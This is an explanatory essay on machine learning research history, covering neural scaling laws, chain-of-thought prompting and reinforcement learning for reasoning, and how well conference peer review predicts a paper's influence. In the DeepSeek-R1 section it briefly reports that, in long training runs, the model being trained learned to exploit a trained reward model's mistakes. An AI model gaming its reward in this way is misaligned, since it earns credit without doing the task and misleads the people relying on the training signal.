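L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and C the compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Each formula holds when the other resources aren't the bottleneck. For instance, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95.

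The largest models in the study had about 1.5 billion parameters. At the study's standard length of 131 billion tokens, such a run takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 14 petaFLOPS-days, and the compute formula gives

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / 14)^0.050 ≈ 2.33

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,500 petaFLOPS-days. For that much compute the formula gives

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / 3,500)^0.050 ≈ 1.77

So 250 times the compute should lower the loss by 24%. In terms of probabilities, the model would typically give the correct next token a 17% chance instead of 10%. (The formula strictly applies to training with small batches, but correcting for this changes the loss by only a few percent.)

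### Learning curves before 2020

Researchers had long studied how error falls as a program sees more examples. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) cites attempts from 1993 and 1999 to predict performance on larger datasets. Theorists had derived power laws, usually with exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would mean error falls quickly. In 2001, Banko and Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words, using up to a billion words of text, and the programs' error also seemed to follow a power law.

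In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu tested whether the pattern held across modern neural networks. They shuffled each training set and cut it into pieces, each about twice as large as the one before. For each piece, they searched for the model size with the lowest error on a fixed set of test examples. The experiments took roughly 50 years of GPU time.

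| Task | Largest training set | Exponent | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4.5 million sentence pairs | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | 40% of a billion-word collection | 0.066 | 36,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | 4% of the same collection | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Image recognition | 800 pictures in each of 1,000 classes | 0.309 | 9 times |
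| Speech recognition | 11,940 hours | 0.299 | 10 times |

The last column is calculated from the exponents. It is only a rough comparison because the tasks use different measures of error. Still, a reader deciding where best to spend money would have been unlikely to choose language modeling. Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need "significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy."

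They also reported that better designs and optimizers lowered the curve without changing its exponent, so they suggested comparing designs on small datasets and then scaling up the best one. That advice fails if one design has a steeper curve than another, as Gundlach and colleagues later found for transformers and LSTMs.

The study did attract notice. A 2018 blog post summarizing it, also titled *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*, called it "a really wonderful study" that might affect company strategies.

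Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, criticized the Baidu method for needing an expensive search over large models. They proposed a single formula for both resources, where n is the amount of data and m the number of parameters:

error ≈ a n^(−α) + b m^(−β) + c

The constant c is the irreducible error. The full formula also corrects for very small models that do little better than guessing. The researchers tested the formula on six image datasets and three text datasets, with models of up to about 45 million parameters. In one test they fitted it to models with at most 1/16 of the full number of parameters and 1/8 of the data, then predicted the results of larger runs. The predictions were off by an average of 4.5% on ImageNet and 0.5% on a collection of Wikipedia text.

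Rosenfeld and colleagues even used the formula to find the combination of model size and data that would reach a given error with the least computation. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted their paper, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, for 2020. The publication index AMiner lists 122 citations for it, which is modest for a paper that anticipated so much of what followed.

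### OpenAI's recipe

Kaplan and colleagues covered a much wider range. Their models had 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that store word vectors, and their training data ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The compute trend held across eight orders of magnitude. The network's shape mattered little by comparison. One model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones.

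They also worked out how to spend a growing budget:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended that a developer with ten times the compute use about five times as many parameters but only twice as much data. It also recommended stopping training while the loss was still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach. It estimated that this would take 65% less compute to reach the same loss than the usual practice of training a smaller model almost to its limit. The paper summarized its advice as "Big models may be more important than big data."

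"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful language tasks, and suggested that smooth progress in the loss could hide sudden changes in ability. It offered no theory of why the laws held, so there was no firm way to know when to trust them.

The researchers' formulas also conflicted with each other at very large scale. The recommended amount of training data grew so slowly with compute that, at around 10,000 petaFLOPS-days, the compute formula would predict a lower loss than the data formula allowed. They put the uncertainty in that figure at a factor of ten in either direction. OpenAI would soon train GPT-3 with about a third of that compute, close to the point where its researchers expected the laws to fail.

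### GPT-3 as the test

OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020, along with seven smaller models trained on the same mix of text. The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Their loss continued to follow a power law, with only small deviations, across roughly another hundredfold increase in compute. The calculated loss of 1.77 wasn't an exact target, because the training text differed from that of the earlier study.

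Lower loss brought some abilities but not others, and OpenAI could not have predicted which ones from the smooth loss curve. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, could add or subtract two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, while GPT-3 almost always got them right. But when GPT-3 had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance after seeing a few examples.

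*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-3 as a product of Kaplan and colleagues' advice. OpenAI followed the general direction of that advice more than its numbers. Under the published constants, a model trained with GPT-3's compute would have had at least 300 billion parameters.

### Why Baidu's result changed so little

*Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* reports a revived debate over which company deserves credit. Baidu clearly published a power law for language models first, so the more interesting question is why no comparable investment followed.

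Architecture partly explains why the significance of Baidu's result went unrecognized. Baidu's language models were recurrent networks, although the transformer paper had come out six months before Baidu's. Kaplan and colleagues later found that LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later words. Anyone who had spent heavily to extend Baidu's curves would therefore have been scaling up the weaker architecture. But this was no reason to dismiss the result in 2017, because the Baidu team had found that the exponent didn't depend on the architecture.

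The range of scale probably mattered more. Baidu's training sets spanned two to three factors of ten, and the team often ran out of GPU memory on the largest models. Some of these runs drifted above the trend until the researchers retuned them. The compute trend covered eight factors of ten, so extending it by two or three more was much less risky.

OpenAI's paper also stated a plan for using a fixed compute budget, while Baidu's work started from a fixed dataset. In Baidu's experiments, the best model size grew more slowly than the data, which was a reason to collect more text rather than build a model with 175 billion parameters. But a plan alone can't have been enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues had one in 2019, along with accurate extrapolations, and no developer is known to have built a very large model because of it.

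OpenAI was also ready to spend. Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in it in July 2019, and several of the scaling paper's contributors went on to build GPT-3. *The Final "Ilya's Papers to Carmack" Paper*, a commentary on the work, argues that as training costs rose, the laboratory's most important question became how best to spend its next dollar. Other wealthy companies could read the same scaling paper in January 2020, but none announced a dense language model as large as GPT-3 until nearly a year after GPT-3's release. This is fairly strong evidence that, of the things needed to build such a model, willingness to spend was the scarcest.

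OpenAI may have wanted a much larger model anyway, in which case the measurements mainly gave its leaders confidence in a decision they already favored. Only dated budget documents could show how much the measurements changed the plan.

### The wrong split between parameters and data

In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported that Kaplan's recipe used too little data. As Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recount in *Chinchilla Scaling*, the DeepMind team trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They concluded that a developer who doubles the model's size should also double the training data. The two rules diverge quickly as budgets grow:

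| With 1,000 times more compute | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 155 times more | 6.5 times more |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 32 times more | 32 times more |

One of the team's three methods used almost the same formula as Rosenfeld and colleagues:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains the term with N as the error from a network of limited size, and the term with D as the error from limited data. If compute is fixed at C = 6ND, the loss is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). When α and β are equal, the best N and D both grow as the square root of C.

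The DeepMind team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed the company's earlier Gopher model, which had four times as many parameters and used a similar amount of compute. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb. GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Following the new rule with GPT-3's compute would have meant training a model with about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

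A week after the DeepMind paper appeared, *is the scaling race finally on* called it "a bombshell" and attributed the difference from Kaplan and colleagues' results mostly to better learning-rate schedules and AdamW. Later reanalyses put more weight on other causes. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the discrepancy to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters.

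Kaplan and colleagues had left word vectors out of their parameter counts because the trends looked cleaner without them. This excluded most of the parameters in their smaller networks. One network with two layers and 128-entry vectors had about 0.4 million parameters by their count, but the vectors for its 50,257-token vocabulary added another 6.4 million. In a network with 48 layers and 1,600-entry vectors, the word vectors made up only about 5% of the total. The larger network had about 3,750 times as many parameters as the smaller one by their count, but only about 230 times as many with word vectors included. Leaving them out made the ideal model size appear to grow faster than it did.

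In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) approximately reproduced Kaplan's result by copying its settings, then looked for changes that would remove the difference. They found three causes: the uncounted computation in the network's last layer, optimizer settings that didn't suit every model size, and a warmup that was too long for small models. During warmup, the learning rate rises gradually from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size, so a short run could spend much of its training at a learning rate that was too low.

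Hoffmann and colleagues' correction also contained a mistake, which made their third method disagree with the other two. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the disagreement came from a problem in fitting the curve and from rounding the published constants. Once they fixed both, all three methods agreed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that Hoffmann and colleagues' advice holds when researchers vary the assumptions behind it.

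GPT-3 could succeed despite the wrong split of compute between model size and data because the loss changes slowly near the best model size. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Their more consequential claim, that bigger training runs would keep lowering the loss, was correct. The error did little to reduce the work's importance for capabilities, as was also true of the faulty proof in the Adam paper.

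### Capability gains without a new method

Scaling research can raise capabilities without a new kind of network or optimizer, by improving how developers divide a compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of 65% less compute corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of nearly 3, and Gundlach and colleagues put the later correction at 3.7 for 2023 levels of compute.

A scaling law can also persuade developers to spend more on compute, an effect that compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure. GPT-3 took about 250 times as much compute as a standard run of the largest models in the scaling study. Even if the study contributed only a little to the decision to use that much compute, it may have affected capabilities more than most new methods do. An assessor who looked only for new architectures and training techniques would have classified all these papers as harmless measurement.

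### Scaling laws in 2025 and 2026

Developers now often depart from the 20-token rule on purpose. Qwen3-8B was trained on about 4,500 tokens per parameter. The rule minimizes the cost of training, but a company that serves millions of users also pays each time the model runs, and a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Kaplan and colleagues had mentioned this advantage of smaller models in 2020.

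The best ratio also depends on the quality of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite 2024 work that found higher-quality data calls for fewer tokens per parameter. Because text is limited, researchers have adapted the formula to repeated data. They replace D with a smaller effective amount, since a model learns less from a second reading of a document than from the first.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends treating a scaling law as a local description of experiments rather than a universal theorem, because the slope can change between ranges. The link between loss and ability is also unsettled. Manning's *The Birth of Hyperscale (pretraining)* has a section on "Smooth Loss, Jagged Evals" and inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on a task even as their overall loss improves.

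## Chain-of-thought prompting and reinforcement learning for reasoning

Language models solve many problems better when they write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Researchers first got this behavior through chain-of-thought prompting, which means showing the model worked examples or asking it for steps. Later they used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. In this method, a model attempts a task many times and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Neither method helps a weak base model much, so an experiment that failed could succeed a few years later on a stronger model.

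### One arithmetic prompt, with and without steps

GPT-3's users often gave it a few solved examples of a task followed by a new question, and the model continued the pattern without further training. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the intermediate reasoning steps to the examples. The table shows a shortened version of one of the paper's illustrations.

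| | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? | The same |
| Example answer | 11 | 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| New question | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many has it now? | The same |
| Model's answer | 27 | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token it generates. If it has to answer immediately, it must do all the arithmetic in one pass through its layers, but if it writes "23 − 20 = 3" first, it can use that result in the next step.

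### From written explanations to scratchpads

In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling, Yogatama and colleagues built a dataset of 100,000 algebra questions, each with an answer and a written explanation. They trained a network to produce the explanation before the answer, because going directly from question to answer was too hard to learn. They claimed only that the results were promising for the narrow task of "inducing arithmetic programs".

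Some GPT-3 users found in 2020 that a large model could reason step by step without special training. Players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, got correct answers to arithmetic problems by having a character explain each step. They posted examples on internet forums but didn't measure how often the trick worked. In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell published the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", also without testing it on a benchmark. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) tested that prompt on a set of arithmetic word problems, where it raised the accuracy of a newer version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 72.2%.

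Two other precursors appeared in late 2021. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems with written solutions. After further training on such solutions, GPT-3 solved 33% of the problems. The team then trained a second model, called a verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. Having GPT-3 write many solutions to each problem and keeping the one the verifier rated highest raised the score to 55%. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained transformers to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad", and the models became much better at long addition and at working out what a computer program would do. A 2022 survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describes the scratchpad work as focused particularly on programs.

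When Wei and colleagues started, specialists already knew that working in steps helped models with algebra, school arithmetic and running code. Wei and colleagues added evidence that a few examples could produce the same behavior on many kinds of task without further training.

### Small models got worse

Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand and used them on four arithmetic benchmarks, with a separate set of four for a multiple-choice one. They tested five families of models. These are some of their results on GSM8K:

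| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

(The GPT-3 models are versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and their sizes are the team's best guess.)

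The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often failed to reach an answer. Google's largest PaLM model narrowly beat the 55% that Cobbe's team had achieved with a trained model and a verifier.

The 62-billion-parameter PaLM with steps also beat the 540-billion-parameter one without them. Google trained both on about the same amount of text, so the larger model took almost nine times as much compute, and the compute-equivalent gain on this benchmark was higher still. For the 8-billion-parameter model it was below 1. (This comparison leaves out the cost of running the model, which rises because the answers are longer.)

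Testing at several model sizes would have misled people here, though it is a good way to detect a gain that grows smoothly with compute. Writing steps lowered the score of the three smallest GPT-3 models by 1.7, 1.9 and 1.6 percentage points. Those results gave no sign of the 31-point gain at 175 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues wrote that nobody could have predicted the success by extrapolating from small models.

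"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested why the steps helped, using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. LaMDA solved 6.5% of the GSM8K math problems when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote out its reasoning steps first. It solved 5.4% when it wrote only an equation first, 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots to give itself more computation, and 6.1% when it explained its answer afterwards. The benefit therefore seems to come from working through the problem in words before answering, rather than from extra computation alone.

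Four months later, Kojima and colleagues showed that even the examples were unnecessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then asked for the final answer. With the largest version of GPT-3, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier set of arithmetic problems. Accuracy on the easier set depended on the wording, reaching 57.5% with "Let's think" but only 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." The method did not help on questions that mostly needed common sense, or with the smaller of the 17 models they tried.

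The original GPT-3 improved too, which suggests that the AI Dungeon players had found a real effect. A researcher with access to the model could probably have demonstrated it in 2020, about 18 months before Wei and colleagues did. This probably wasn't possible in 2019, because OpenAI's best model then was GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and models of roughly that size did worse when prompted with reasoning steps in the 2022 tests.

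Wei and colleagues concluded that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a language model can do. They asked which other prompting methods might extend the range of tasks a model can do, and wanted to bring reasoning to smaller, cheaper models. They did not propose training a model on its own successful reasoning.

### Rewarding correct solutions

In March 2022, Zelikman, Wu and Goodman published STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). They had a model write a solution to every question in a training set, trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. When the model failed, they told it the answer and had it write a justification. Their 6-billion-parameter model solved about 11% of GSM8K problems, compared with about 6% after training to give the answer directly.

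Reinforcement learning for reasoning follows the same loop but also learns from failures. For each question, the model writes several solutions, with some randomness so that they differ. A program checks each final answer against the known one or, if the solution is code, runs it on tests. Training then makes the tokens in correct solutions more likely and those in wrong solutions less likely, and the updated model moves on to new questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives automatic checking as one reason this training became central to reasoning models. Earlier methods relied on people to say which of two answers they preferred. Collecting these preferences costs far more than automatic checking, and what they measure is less clearly defined.

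The developer still has to decide how strongly to reinforce each solution. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, compares each solution with the others for the same question. If solution i gets the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes four solutions and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

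| Correct solutions out of 4 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reinforce | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none to discourage |

Training strongly reinforces a correct solution when correct solutions are rare. If all four solutions to a question are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from that question.

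GRPO modifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 method whose paper never appeared at a conference. PPO usually trains a second large network to estimate the reward a partial solution will earn, then compares the actual reward with that estimate. GRPO compares it with the group's average reward instead, so the developer doesn't need to hold another large model in memory.

### A memory-saving method in a paper about data

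*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) introduced GRPO almost a year before DeepSeek-R1 made it famous. The Chinese company DeepSeek had built a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. The paper credited the model's ability first to a careful method of collecting 120 billion tokens of mathematical text from the web, and second to GRPO, a variant of PPO that improved reasoning and used less memory.

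The results supported that order. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the base model scored 36.2%. Training on worked solutions raised this to 46.8%, and GRPO then raised it to 51.7%.

Shao and colleagues also investigated why reinforcement learning worked. They had the models answer each question many times, before and after GRPO. The most common answer was right more often after GRPO, but the share of questions with at least one right answer did not rise. They concluded that the improvement seemed to come from bringing out correct answers the models could already produce, "rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities".

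A reader in early 2024 therefore had good reasons to see GRPO as a modest engineering improvement. Its inventors had described it that way, the gain was about five points, and their own analysis suggested that it added no basic ability. DeepSeek still used GRPO in its general-purpose model DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, and Alibaba used it in Qwen2.5-Math that September. These teams recognized within months that GRPO was useful, but their adoption of it doesn't show that they expected it to produce a new kind of model.

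### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, but it published few details of the method. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised o1's score to 83%. In programming contests, OpenAI put GPT-4o at the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 at the 89th. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reinforcement learning, because OpenAI did not say which base model it had started from.

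DeepSeek published a much cleaner experiment four months later. As it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company took its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and applied GRPO directly, without first training it on human solutions. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. Over 10,400 training steps, each with 16 solutions to 32 questions, the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the team took the most common of several answers. (The first version of the paper gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%.)

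The solutions grew longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Without being shown how, the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote solutions that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make the released R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on examples.

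The algorithm was the same one DeepSeek had published in 2024, but most of the conditions had changed:

| | DeepSeekMath, February 2024 | R1-Zero, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7 billion parameters, already trained on worked solutions | 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion used per token |
| Reward | A trained model's rating | Fixed rules that check the answer and format |
| Solutions per question | 64 | 16 |
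| Longest solution allowed | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Score before and after | 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH | 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME |

The stronger base model probably mattered a great deal, but this comparison can't isolate its effect. A limit of 1,024 tokens leaves no room for a solution that runs to several thousand. DeepSeek reports that accuracy and response length jumped when it doubled the limit late in R1-Zero's training. DeepSeek also avoided trained reward models for reasoning because, in long runs, the model being trained learned to exploit their mistakes.

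### Why a base model has to be good enough first

Base-model strength matters because, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains, a model that never produces a correct solution gets no reward to learn from. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
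|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

If a base model succeeds in only 0.01% of its attempts, a developer must generate about 10,000 solutions to get one correct solution. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts gives a usable signal on most questions, and the signal improves as training continues. A moderately better base model can therefore make a hopeless experiment practical.

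In 2019 nobody had a language model that could solve competition problems even occasionally, and careful reinforcement learning could not have made up for that. The vision transformer's value, by contrast, was hidden from researchers who lacked Google's 300 million images, a dataset that already existed. An assessor who tried reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2019 and recorded a failure would have been right until developers elsewhere trained better base models for unrelated reasons.

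STaR is a partial example. It described the essential loop in March 2022, and the loop produced a useful but unspectacular gain on a 6-billion-parameter model. Much of the limit probably lay in the model rather than the method. It is unclear whether the same loop would have worked on the largest models of 2022, because no developer is known to have published that experiment at the scale of R1-Zero.

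### New abilities, or better use of old ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current methods add no fundamentally new reasoning. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. An invented example with two problems shows why the choice of k matters:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
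|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A per attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Average pass@128 | 96% | 50% |

Training has made the model four times as reliable on the first attempt, yet it can no longer solve problem B at all.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained counterpart.

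A model that tries a problem 128 times may hit the right number by accident, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the base model had solved. At least one solution was valid in 24 of 25 cases from GSM8K and 5 of 6 clear cases from the AIME. They got similar results on programming, where passing every test by chance is nearly impossible. By contrast, training a model on solutions from a stronger model did let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

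The finding extends what Shao and colleagues noticed in 2024. The training can still add substantial capability. Somebody who wants one answer to a question can't use a model that is right once in 128 attempts, unless there is a practical way to tell which attempt succeeded. Reliability also compounds over long tasks, so improving it can let a model complete tasks that it couldn't before in any practical number of attempts. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and a model gets each step right half the time, it will finish about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it will finish more than a third of the time.

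*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* similarly argues, using theory and experiments, that a model can build longer chains of reasoning that were absent from the base model by improving at small tasks it can already solve. Other replies accept that the usual training has a ceiling and try to raise it. In May 2025, NVIDIA researchers reported that much longer training on more varied problems let a 1.5-billion-parameter model solve some that its starting model had failed in every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the ceiling to the hardest problems, which give no reward because the model never solves them, and argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can get past it.

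*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, published in October 2026, still describes the question as debated. It cites evidence that base models can already backtrack and verify their work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. In one cited study, starting the base model's answer with a short cue taken from the training data, such as "Alright" for Alibaba's Qwen3, recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. That is hard to explain if the training had mostly taught that model new skills. Both sides may be right about different training runs, since a short run on familiar problems gives a model much less opportunity to learn new skills than a long run on problems slightly too hard for it.

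## How well peer review predicts influence

Unlike histories of famous ideas, conference reviews cover ordinary papers too. The main machine learning conferences collect dated scores for thousands of papers a year, so researchers can check whether the papers that reviewers scored higher went on to have more influence.

### What reviewers judge

In 2014, NeurIPS told reviewers to consider whether a paper's claims were sound and well supported, how clearly it was written, how original it was, and how significant it was, then give it a single score from 1 to 10. Reviewers still scored quality, clarity, originality and significance in 2025, according to Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that the overall rating at ICLR follows the reviewer's score for contribution most closely, and soundness next.

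Of the four review criteria, "significance" comes closest to capability significance. But the 2014 instructions told reviewers to consider whether other people were likely to use the ideas or build on them, not how much compute a method would save. Reviewers also read about finished experiments, which made their task easier than the one a regulator would face. Researchers have mostly checked reviewers' record against citations.

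### Two committees for the same paper

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS 2014 program, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the experiment and its aftermath. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat of the experiment by the 2021 chairs.

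| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Share with conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.4% | 50.6% |

About half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again. Many of these decisions were close. In 2021 senior reviewers could mark a decision as one that could go either way, and counting those cases as agreement lowers the share of papers with conflicting decisions to 16.0%.

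The committees agreed even less about the best papers. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a special mention and the other picked 25, but only 3 were on both lists. An assessor looking for the rare project that matters a great deal would be making the kind of judgment on which reviewers are least consistent.

ICLR seems to have a similar problem. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) finds that 10,416 of 27,142 submissions from 2019 to 2025 had average scores close to the point where a paper had an even chance of acceptance. ICLR accepted 47% of them. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) simulated second committees for ICLR papers and estimated that 20–25% of decisions would change. He found no robust trend in this rate between 2017 and 2025, although submissions grew almost 24-fold. The true rate may be higher, because the simulation produced less disagreement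 than the 2021 experiment when he assumed four reviewers per paper.

### How much of a score is noise

Cortes and Lawrence split the score that reviewer j gave paper i into three parts:

score = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the part of the judgment that all reviewers share, bⱼ is reviewer j's overall generosity, and εᵢⱼ is that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. Their estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. After correcting for generosity, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

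Averaging several scores cancels out some of this. If R₁ is the reliability of one reviewer's score, meaning the share of its variation that reflects differences between papers, then the average of k reviewers has a reliability of

Rₖ = k R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) R₁)

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) puts the reliability of a single ICLR 2025 review score at 0.327. Reliability rises to 0.663 with about four reviewers, the average number per paper, and would reach about 0.83 with ten.

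Noise of this size only moderately weakens the correlation between review scores and any other measure. It multiplies the correlation by the square root of the scores' reliability. If the shared judgment of four reviewers had a correlation of 0.50 with later citations, their average score would still have a correlation of about 0.41. If the observed correlation is close to zero, noise can't be the main reason.

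### Scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other papers had cited the submissions. They found all 414 accepted papers and 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones. They used the logarithm of each paper's citation count so that a few heavily cited papers wouldn't dominate the result.

| Papers | What reviewers scored | Correlation with citations |
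|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Quality, from 1 to 10 | 0.05 |
| Accepted | Potential for major impact, yes or no | 0.16 |
| Accepted | Reviewer's confidence in the review | 0.25 |
| Rejected | Quality, from 1 to 10 | 0.22 |

The standard errors are about 0.04 to 0.05, so the first figure is indistinguishable from zero. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones. One rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

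Part of the contrast between accepted and rejected papers is a statistical effect called restriction of range. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and differences within such a narrow band can't explain much. If r is the correlation among all submissions and u is the spread of scores in the selected group divided by the spread among all of them, the correlation within the group is approximately

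r u / √(1 − r² + r² u²)

If review scores are normally distributed and a conference accepts the top quarter of papers, the standard deviation of scores among accepted papers is 0.49 times that of all submissions, compared with 0.73 times among rejected papers.

| Correlation among all submissions | Among accepted papers | Among rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
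| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

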